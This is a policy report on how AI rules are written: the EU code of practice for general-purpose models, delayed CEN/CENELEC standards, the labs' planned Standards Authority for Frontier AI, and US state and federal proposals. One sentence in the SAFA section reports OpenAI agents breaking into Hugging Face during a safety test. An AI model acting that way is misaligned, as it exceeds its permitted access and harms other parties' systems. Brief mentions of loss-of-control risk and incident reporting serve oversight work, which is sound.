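The Act has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and another for general-purpose models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy. Providers must also document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

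Harmonised standards can cover either set of rules. Until one is available for general-purpose models, their providers can rely on a code of practice.

The code gives companies less legal protection than a standard would because, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes, it does not bring a presumption of conformity. But the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

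The Act also says who may help write a code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may invite model providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*. Civil society groups, academics and other experts "may support the process", a weaker role. If the code was late or inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation on which member states vote. This gave companies a reason to cooperate, because refusing might have led to binding rules that they had less influence over.

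### How the experts wrote the code

The AI Office opened the process with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants on 30 September 2024. It had appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Marta Ziosi, whose interviews with standards experts inform much of the criticism of ISO, was a vice-chair of the risk assessment group.

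The chairs wrote the text themselves. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected written comments and held meetings after each one. Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft. The chairs held separate workshops with model providers. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

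The final code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that this left companies three weeks before their duties began. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate.

Participants never voted on the text. Unlike the leaders of an ISO committee, the code's chairs could read an objection, reject it and move on. This probably saved more time than any other feature of the process, but it also means that the 1,000 listed contributors, who all had a chance to comment, did not necessarily agree with the text.

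### What the safety and security chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to models with systemic risk, which few companies make. It contains ten commitments. A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will assess and manage severe risks, and gives it to the AI Office. For each model, it then has to:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.
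2. Analyse each risk, using tests of the model and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, by comparing them with tiers that the company has defined in advance. If they are not acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.
4. Protect the model against misuse and its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) against theft, at least by insiders and attackers who don't work for a state.
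5. Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, and keep the report up to date.

Companies must normally also use independent evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. After a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a major security breach such as stolen weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

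The chapter is closer to a management standard than a test method. It doesn't say which benchmarks to run or what score is too dangerous, and each company sets its own risk tiers. The AI Office can challenge a weak choice, since it sees the framework and the reports. Outsiders will find this harder, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

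A formal standard might not settle what level of risk is acceptable either. CEN and CENELEC are drafting one on risk management for high-risk systems, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that the standard will require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but will not specify the levels. The companies and countries involved might never agree on a number, so both sets of drafters left the choice to the provider.

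### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the code, now lists 21. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, so the code covers most of the leading Western developers. Many of the others are small companies to which the safety and security chapter doesn't apply.

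xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. None of China's leading developers is on the list, although their open-weight models are among the most capable that anyone can download.

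Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt a company from the Act. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for new models since August 2026, and from August 2027 it can enforce them for models that were on the market before the rules began (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that refused, such as Meta, has to build its own case for compliance. The AI Office may well compare that case with the code, so the code could influence even companies that rejected it.

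### The slower route through CEN and CENELEC

The standards for high-risk systems come from JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

| | Code of practice | Standards for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2024 | May 2023 (Commission's request) |
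| Original deadline | 2 May 2025 | April 2025 |
| Extended deadline | None | August 2025 |
| First finished text | 10 July 2025 | July 2026 |
| First legal effect | 1 August 2025 | 14 October 2026 |
| Position in October 2026 | Complete | One harmonised standard; the rest in development |

The code took about ten months to produce and approve. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, took 41 months from the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a concrete framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life. The standard gained legal effect when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, which Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates to October.

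The comparison is somewhat unfair to JTC 21. The European Commission made its request more than a year before the Act was final, so the committee had to start work while the legal requirements were still changing. A harmonised standard also has to be more exact than the code. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said its reviewers check that requirements leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests are reproducible. The code's safety and security chapter would probably fail that check because it lets companies choose many of their own tests.

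The Commission's Joint Research Centre found in 2024 that the committee also often struggled to reach consensus on new projects and their scope. CEN and CENELEC said in slides published by the Council of the EU that many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

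JTC 21 could not simply copy ISO's work. The Commission had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management rules because it had a different purpose and a different concept of risk. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. This kept the text under European control but gave the drafters more to write.

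### The shortcut of October 2025

By April 2025, CEN and CENELEC had told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. On 30 September 2025, their technical boards, which supervise the committees, postponed new AI projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry, when national bodies and the public comment on a draft. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the boards accepted that some of the postponed proposals met a market need.

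Two weeks later the boards went further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts already active in the committee who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments". If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote and leave comments from the enquiry for the next edition.

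Several of the key people involved opposed the move, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). Their opposition is understandable, because experts who had spent years on a draft would lose control of it near the end, and volunteers from small organisations would probably have little influence in a group chosen for speed. Postponing comments is also risky for a standard with legal force. If a consumer group found a gap during the enquiry, companies could still use the first edition to claim a presumption of conformity until JTC 21 finished the second.

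CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the public enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. The Commission would also still review each standard before citing it. These are real safeguards, and the code of practice never had an equivalent of a ballot among national bodies. But the boards had promised participants a different process, and were now using the code's method of having a few experts write the text.

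CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The risk management draft went out in June 2026, and Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards* lists it as still in development, along with the texts on logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two bodies therefore seem likely to miss at least part of their target.

### A delayed law and an open-ended stopgap

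The missing standards helped delay parts of the AI Act. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose recitals cite the late standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation 2026/1744*, 2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

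The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on time, in August 2025. They would have applied without the code, but the code weakened the case of some companies that had called for a pause, because it gave the Commission practical guidance to offer on systemic risk.

The code was meant to last only until harmonised standards replaced it. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the code first. JTC 21 could not easily have started work on them on its own initiative, because the September 2025 pause would have covered such a project.

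If the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the first standard for general-purpose models would gain legal effect in mid-2030. Waiting would let the AI Office learn from the companies' reports which parts of the code work, and testing methods may mature in the meantime. But the code, which 13 people finished in under a year on the understanding that it was temporary, could govern frontier AI in Europe for five years.

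### Complaints about the code

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that companies had privileged access to the drafting. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants relied on written comments and large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Since nobody voted on the text, access to the chairs was the main way to influence it.

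There is a fair case for separate workshops. The chairs needed to know what companies could test and how long the tests took, and developers would not discuss security in front of 1,000 people. The published drafts let outsiders see what had changed, though not always who had asked for the changes. The chairs could have corrected much of the imbalance by giving civil society groups the same number of closed sessions and publishing a summary of every meeting.

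Critics also objected that the drafts became weaker. The first draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third made this assessment optional, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code partly reversed the change by requiring signatories to look for risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is still not one of the four risks that they must all assess.

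The chairs had a legal reason for narrowing the list. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models, whereas much simpler software can discriminate against job applicants. The high-risk rules are a more natural place to address such discrimination, but they have since been delayed until December 2027, which leaves a longer gap than the chairs could have foreseen.

Companies thought the code too strict, and Meta's refusal to sign it suggests that industry did not simply write it. These objections don't show that the code struck the right balance, because a company can win large concessions and still complain about the rest.

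Another concern is that the Commission does several jobs that would be split among different organisations in a standards body. Its AI Office selected the chairs, ran the process and took part in judging the result. It now enforces the rules and chairs a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the code. The Commission can answer that, unlike a company consortium, it is a public authority accountable to the European Parliament and the courts.

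The Omnibus has weakened one of the checks on the code. Under the old Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed the code together. The new text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the decision to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. It also removes the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by an implementing act. Such an act would have put the code to a vote of the member states, although companies that refused to sign may welcome the removal of this power.

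### Complaints about the standards bodies

Corporate Europe Observatory makes similar charges against JTC 21 in *Bias baked in* (2025), arguing that the technology industry dominates European AI standard-setting and works "behind closed doors". The group found that more than half of the committee members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies.

The Commission disputes this. Its reply to the Ombudsman cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The two counts are hard to reconcile, partly because a consultant might count as independent in one and as industry in the other. Outsiders can't check the Commission's figure because the results are on an internal platform. The Commission has no record of the experts' employers, and the committee's code of conduct forbids participants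 from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

The number of participants may matter less than who has time to draft. The standards bodies have a better record on this than their critics sometimes acknowledge. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards. ETUC, the European trade union body, leads the committee's work on inclusiveness, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start. The EU funds part of this participation, giving ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, though these sums cover all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

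Another complaint about harmonised standards is their price. The code is free to download, whereas the German edition of EN 18286 starts at €149.80, according to DIN (2026). In 2024, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for standards cited in the Official Journal, which now include EN 18286. It refuses to disclose drafts and minutes, arguing that they have no legal effect and that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's business. People can therefore comment during the public enquiry, but they gain a right to the text only once it is too late to change it.

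Courts offer only limited help to someone who thinks a standard is too weak. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards as part of EU law. But CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so a challenger would normally have to contest the Commission's decision to cite the standard, and individuals rarely have standing to do so. Member states and the European Parliament can lodge formal objections, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation. The code is no easier to challenge, because it is voluntary and it isn't clear that the Commission's finding of adequacy is a binding act that a court could annul.

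Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about the standards to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully and is working to involve civil society more, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

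The group had also asked for rules on conflicts of interest like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission answered that such rules would exclude AI providers from JTC 21 and deprive it of expertise it needs. The code's drafting process offers a possible solution, because its chairs had to be independent of the companies, which supplied expertise through comments and workshops but did not write the text. CEN and CENELEC could try the same arrangement for the drafting groups that finish delayed standards, while keeping the national ballot, which the code lacked.

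## The labs' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Its founders would set up the organisation that writes the rules, whereas the EU let companies advise the experts who wrote its code of practice. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* made the plan public on 24 September 2026. It reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. They do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

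### From a public-private body to a private one

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, started the public discussion on 14 July 2026. He called for a US-led organisation modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, instead of a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The organisation would test the most powerful AI systems before release. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would have to attract excellent technical staff and pay for computing power.

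The three companies first wanted the government to share the work, and the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body. Accounts differ on why the plan stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft order lacked support inside the administration. Both accounts may be right, since Zuckerberg and Huang could have influenced officials. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

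Self-regulation was therefore the companies' second choice. This weakens the suspicion that they designed SAFA to escape federal oversight, although they have chosen to go ahead without it.

Few details of the plan are on the record. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Three days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Private talks had begun before Amodei's appeal, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Most of the details come from The Information's unnamed sources, and other outlets largely repeat its reporting.

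| Part of the plan | Basis |
|---|---|
| A testing body on the FINRA model | Hassabis's public proposal |
| The three companies are working on a standards body | OpenAI's public statement |
| Name, launch date and independence from government | Unnamed sources |
| Tasks and candidates for the leadership | Unnamed sources |
| Membership, enforcement and division of work with the US government's testing centre | Undecided or not set out |

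### What the authority would do

SAFA would have four main tasks, according to 李:

1. Support tests by outside evaluators before a model's release.
2. Set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
3. Turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices.
4. Set the qualifications for independent auditors.

The third task would start from the safety policies that developers began to publish in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised such policies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the evaluation non-profit METR. At the time of the review, 12 companies had published one. Each policy explains in its own terms how the company will test for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Two companies might both promise stronger safeguards for a model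 that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but use different tests and act on different results. SAFA could specify a common test and the result that would trigger the stronger safeguards.

*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, finds that the companies' frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. The companies could fix the last two by agreement. Thresholds are harder to agree on, and both the EU's experts and its standards committee left them to the provider.

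Setting auditors' qualifications could be SAFA's most influential task. If customers or regulators accepted only auditors that met its criteria, SAFA would in effect decide who could inspect its founders. American accountants largely regulated themselves until 2002, when Congress responded to Enron's collapse by creating a separate, government-supervised board to oversee public companies' auditors. SAFA would have less of a conflict of interest if people outside the audited companies set the criteria and could remove an auditor who was too lenient.

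The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The US government's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), already does some of this work, but some members doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want additional testing on top of what it does. If SAFA repeated CAISSI's tests, developers might get conflicting results and would be tempted to cite the more favourable one. It would be simpler for SAFA to write the test methods and for CAISSI to run the most sensitive tests, especially those that need classified information.

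The working group has also discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The companies have approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界, but they have not formally approached everyone on the list.

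The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Either would bring technical credibility but also potential conflicts of interest. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISSI, and METR evaluates models and might need SAFA's approval as an auditor.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The same three companies already have a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they announced with Microsoft in July 2023. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, promised work on evaluations and benchmarks, and a public library of solutions to support industry standards. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit that identifies best practices, supports standards development, advances research and helps organisations share information.

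In 2025 it published reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities, define risk thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. Its members also agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The reports can help someone write a safety framework, but they mainly describe practices and options, and members are not required to follow them.

According to 李, the founders want SAFA to have more power to secure compliance and perhaps to take part directly in testing. They could have given the Forum these tasks instead. The Forum includes companies outside the SAFA plan, and Meta's chief executive opposed the public-private version, so the founders may have thought a new body would be easier to agree on, though this is a guess.

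One person who had taken part in the Forum's work doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body. SAFA would best answer this criticism by doing something the Forum has not, such as publishing a requirement that one of SAFA's founders does not currently meet.

### How far the plan resembles FINRA

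FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private, industry-funded non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules of conduct, inspects firms, sets exams for brokers and punishes misconduct. SAFA would also be industry-funded and would perform some of the same tasks. But most of FINRA's power comes from federal law, which gives it three things that SAFA would lack.

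The first is compulsory membership. A firm that trades securities with the American public must generally join, so it cannot escape an expensive rule by resigning. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel a firm, and it can bar an individual from working for any member. Finally, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. Firms can appeal these penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court.

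| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None set out |
| Approval of rules | By the SEC, for most rules | No government approval |
| Who decides which businesses are covered | Congress and the SEC | SAFA |
| Board | More public than industry members | Undecided |

According to now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, SAFA's standards would be voluntary, and SAFA itself would decide which models count as frontier models. That is considerable power even without penalties. An AI developer could argue that SAFA's founders had chosen the threshold to catch a competitor, whereas a broker cannot argue that FINRA invented the category of broker for that purpose.

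FINRA's predecessor began under a 1938 law that left membership voluntary, but members could refuse outsiders the better prices they gave one another. Congress made membership compulsory only in 1983. SAFA could likewise start with voluntary membership if joining brought a commercial advantage, such as cheaper insurance or easier access to large customers, but that advantage would also make SAFA more of a barrier to companies outside it.

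FINRA has thousands of member firms, so no single brokerage can easily dominate it. SAFA would have perhaps a handful of members, and all of them would know whose product a proposed rule would delay. It would therefore probably need a board with a majority of outsiders even more than FINRA does.

If Congress made SAFA membership compulsory, it would probably also need to have a government agency supervise SAFA, as the SEC supervises FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court found that FINRA, a private body, was likely exercising government power without enough supervision, and compulsory SAFA membership would raise the same question.

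Even a self-regulator with all these powers can fail. FINRA's own 2009 review found that it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a multibillion-dollar fraud, years before the authorities stopped him. SAFA would start with fewer powers than FINRA and deal with a more difficult subject.

### The case for the plan

The founders' staff know things that an outside standards committee would struggle to find out, such as how models behave before release, which safeguards have failed and how much a test costs to run. The founders could also give SAFA's evaluators access to unreleased models, and SAFA could make this a condition of membership. The British AI Security Institute has to rely on companies' goodwill for such access.

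Three companies can move faster than ISO. They could adopt a standard for testing AI agents as soon as their technical staff agreed on it, then revise it after the next release. ISO's project on testing generative AI still covers only text prompts and answers. Industry funding would also let SAFA pay its drafters.

Recent events have made speed more valuable. 李 mentions that during a safety test, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A rule on how to isolate agents during tests would have been useful within weeks and fairly uncontroversial, since no developer benefits when its agents attack someone else's systems.

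A shared standard would also reduce the competitive pressure to skip tests. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accepted the same tests, none would lose ground to the other two, but all three would still lose ground to developers that stayed outside, including Meta, SpaceX's xAI and the leading Chinese companies. A small group can therefore support moderately burdensome safety rules, but probably not ones that would delay its members by many months.

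Competition law limits this cooperation too. American courts generally accept reasonable industry standards, but rivals that agree to restrict what they sell risk breaking antitrust law. SEC supervision gives FINRA's rules some protection from antitrust claims, but SAFA would have no equivalent. Agreeing on how to test a model should be fairly safe legally, while agreeing to delay new models would be much riskier without government approval.

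### Objections from competitors and critics

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere had published a safety policy under the Seoul commitments, but he objected to who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect. Gomez has an interest of his own, since Cohere competes with all three founders.

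Gomez's worry has a precedent. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the US Supreme Court upheld a finding against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had recruited people to pack a private standards meeting and vote down plastic conduit. If SAFA's founders held most of the votes, they could decide the outcome without packing a meeting. They could address Gomez's concern by giving smaller developers seats and publishing the evidence for each requirement.

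Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, could struggle to meet some standards. If SAFA required companies to be able to withdraw a model after a serious incident, OpenAI could switch off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but an open developer could not recall copies that other people had already downloaded. A requirement to test before release would treat open and closed developers more equally, although a small developer would find it harder to afford.

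Meta and many open developers are not expected to face SAFA's first evaluations, but its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that by then the rules would have been settled without input from open developers. The founders fairly reply that dangerous capabilities matter however a company distributes its model. That justifies covering open models, but it also strengthens the case for letting their developers help draft the rules from the start.

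Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Lobbying by Anthropic, one of the founders, has added to such doubts. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than a rival, the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) quotes a statement, published two days before Hashim's article, in which an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

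Both positions can be accurate, because a bill can impose real duties and still give the government too little power to enforce them. The episode suggests SAFA's founders may support rules they find acceptable and resist ones that let someone else stop a release. Their original request for federal oversight counts against the harshest reading of the episode.

The other main objection is that three American companies would write rules that affect everyone. On 22 September, two days before the plan became public, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the world needed national and international standards. A voluntary SAFA standard would not bind other countries, and under the WTO's tuna ruling it would not count as international unless SAFA opened its membership to them.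 But if the three companies used one method for every product, it would still affect customers abroad.

SAFA could not replace stronger foreign rules. All three founders have signed the EU's code of practice, so they would have to meet its commitments in Europe whatever SAFA decided.

### How California could give the standards force

California's SB 53 could make a SAFA standard partly enforceable, even though the law doesn't mention SAFA. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. If OpenAI wrote in its framework that it would follow SAFA's testing standard and then skipped a required test, the state's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

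This gives the standard some weight, but not much. The penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A competitor that never adopted SAFA's standard would have no duty to follow it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. SAFA fits the companies' part of this arrangement quite well. Common methods would let officials compare companies' results, which is difficult when every framework uses its own terms.

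The second half depends on the state having enough people who can tell a demanding standard from a convenient one. Singer and colleagues say that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate and get enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so other states could copy a weakness in how California treats company-made standards.

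State law could also displace parts of SAFA. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and SAFA could not extend that deadline. SB 813 provides for auditors with government credentials, so the state might refuse to recognise an auditor approved only by SAFA. The mandatory safety standards that the Governor brought up in November could either adopt SAFA's methods or set stricter requirements.

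### The federal deadline for hiring auditors

The White House has also asked companies for some of the same things. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). At a meeting on 3 December with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to dates for carrying it out.

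By 31 December each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. There are also no penalties for missing a date.

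The companies will therefore probably choose their auditors before SAFA has set qualifications for them. Each company could hire a different kind of firm and ask it different questions, so six clean reports might not mean the same thing. SAFA could help by defining what an auditor must see and test, and which findings it must publish. But if SAFA launches in early 2027 and takes several months to write those rules, it may end up basing them on the first audits, and its founders would have a reason to approve whatever their own auditors had already done.

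The accord also reaches further than SAFA because it includes Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders opposed the public-private body, though it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. The task force could become the public partner that SAFA's founders first wanted, or it could make a separate body look unnecessary. In October the task force also told labs to report incidents of AI systems misbehaving (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). SAFA's reporting rules would be most useful if they gave companies one form that met both the task force's and California's requirements.

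### Three bills that could overtake it

Congress could take many of these decisions away from the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for a new regulator in the Commerce Department. All three would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who runs the tests and how much the government prescribes. The last row of the table is an inference from those differences.

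| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
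| Room for SAFA | Advice on test methods | Methods for verifiers, if the regulator accepts them | Methods and safety criteria, if the regulator accepts them |

The FRONTIER Act would leave SAFA the most room to influence regulation. Verifiers would need standards to check models against, and without binding federal ones they might use SAFA's if those were the most detailed available. Standards written by companies could then shape government decisions. The regulator could reduce this risk by reviewing SAFA's standards before verifiers used them, much as the SEC reviews FINRA's rules.

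The SAFE AI Act would leave the least to SAFA. Government staff would test models before companies used them internally or released them, and developers could be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. The bill would also let CAISSI limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability and require meaningful human oversight. Competitors would find it legally risky to agree on such limits among themselves, so legislation could impose limits that SAFA probably couldn't.

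None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft, from June, by Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Without such a clause, SAFA could not offer its members a single set of national rules, because California could always require more.

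None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a sponsor from each party, is still a discussion draft. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if it passed in early 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028. If SAFA launches on time, it could have more than a year to establish its methods before a federal regulator had to decide whether to keep them.

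## Dividing the work between ISO and faster bodies

An outside body can write the detailed, fast-changing documents and leave the general ones to ISO, or it can prepare a draft and hand it to ISO. Roberts and Ziosi recommend dividing the work, and several organisations have tried versions of this. The main difficulty is timing, because ISO's members can change a document most easily before companies and regulators depend on it, when the science behind it is usually least settled.

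### Fifty interviews about fairness

Roberts and Ziosi relied on interviews for their 2025 study because standards work leaves few public records. Many organisations don't disclose who proposed or drafted a standard, and no public dataset shows who has adopted which ones. They looked for interviewees in as many different positions as possible: people who write standards at ISO and similar bodies, people at competing organisations such as consortia, and people in government and business who use the standards. People who write standards have a stake in their own institution, and one interviewee joked that some of them see ISO as the solution to every problem. The study used 50 interviews because, with such a varied group, it takes more of them before new ones stop adding much.

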